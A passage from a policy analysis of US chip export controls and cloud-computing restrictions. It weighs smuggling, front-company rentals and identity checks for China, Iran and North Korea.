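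Hardware controls matter more to the institute than offshore cloud controls, but neither is likely to stop it. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a markup that a laboratory buying eight chips can absorb much more easily than a company buying 10,000. The November rule barely affects the institute, because its rentals are far below the threshold and it can rent from suppliers in China. The most relevant cloud restriction is a condition in a hardware licence that requires Chinese buyers of H200s to keep military users off them, which is hard to enforce.

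The order of importance changes again for Iran and North Korea. Neither has a company like Huawei, and the estimates from ChinaTalk, Epoch AI and King cover only China. Treasury embargoes already forbid Americans to sell chips or rent computing time to either country. Smugglers could still bring in a few servers, much as a college student carried six A100s into China in a case Epoch AI lists. A large cluster is much harder to hide, because somebody has to ship tonnes of equipment, install it and power it for years, and renting through a front company avoids all of those steps.

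Cloud checks therefore probably matter more than additional chip controls for a sanctioned state that wants a lot of computing power and is willing to run its work on someone else's machines. If it insists on secrecy, it is limited to the chips it can smuggle in, and hardware enforcement matters more. The relevant cloud checks are identity checks on ordinary accounts, which would have to catch a modest rental made under a false name. The November rule does not require these checks below its threshold. The Senate's version of Lawler's bill names Iran and North Korea along with China and Russia, so BIS could use it to write such a requirement.

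US cloud restrictions would still leave Chinese clouds available. A Chinese provider that runs Huawei chips could rent them to Iran's government without needing anything from the United States, though it would risk Treasury sanctions. The January 2026 requirement to list remote users in Iran or North Korea covers only licensed chips, which Nvidia has stopped shipping.
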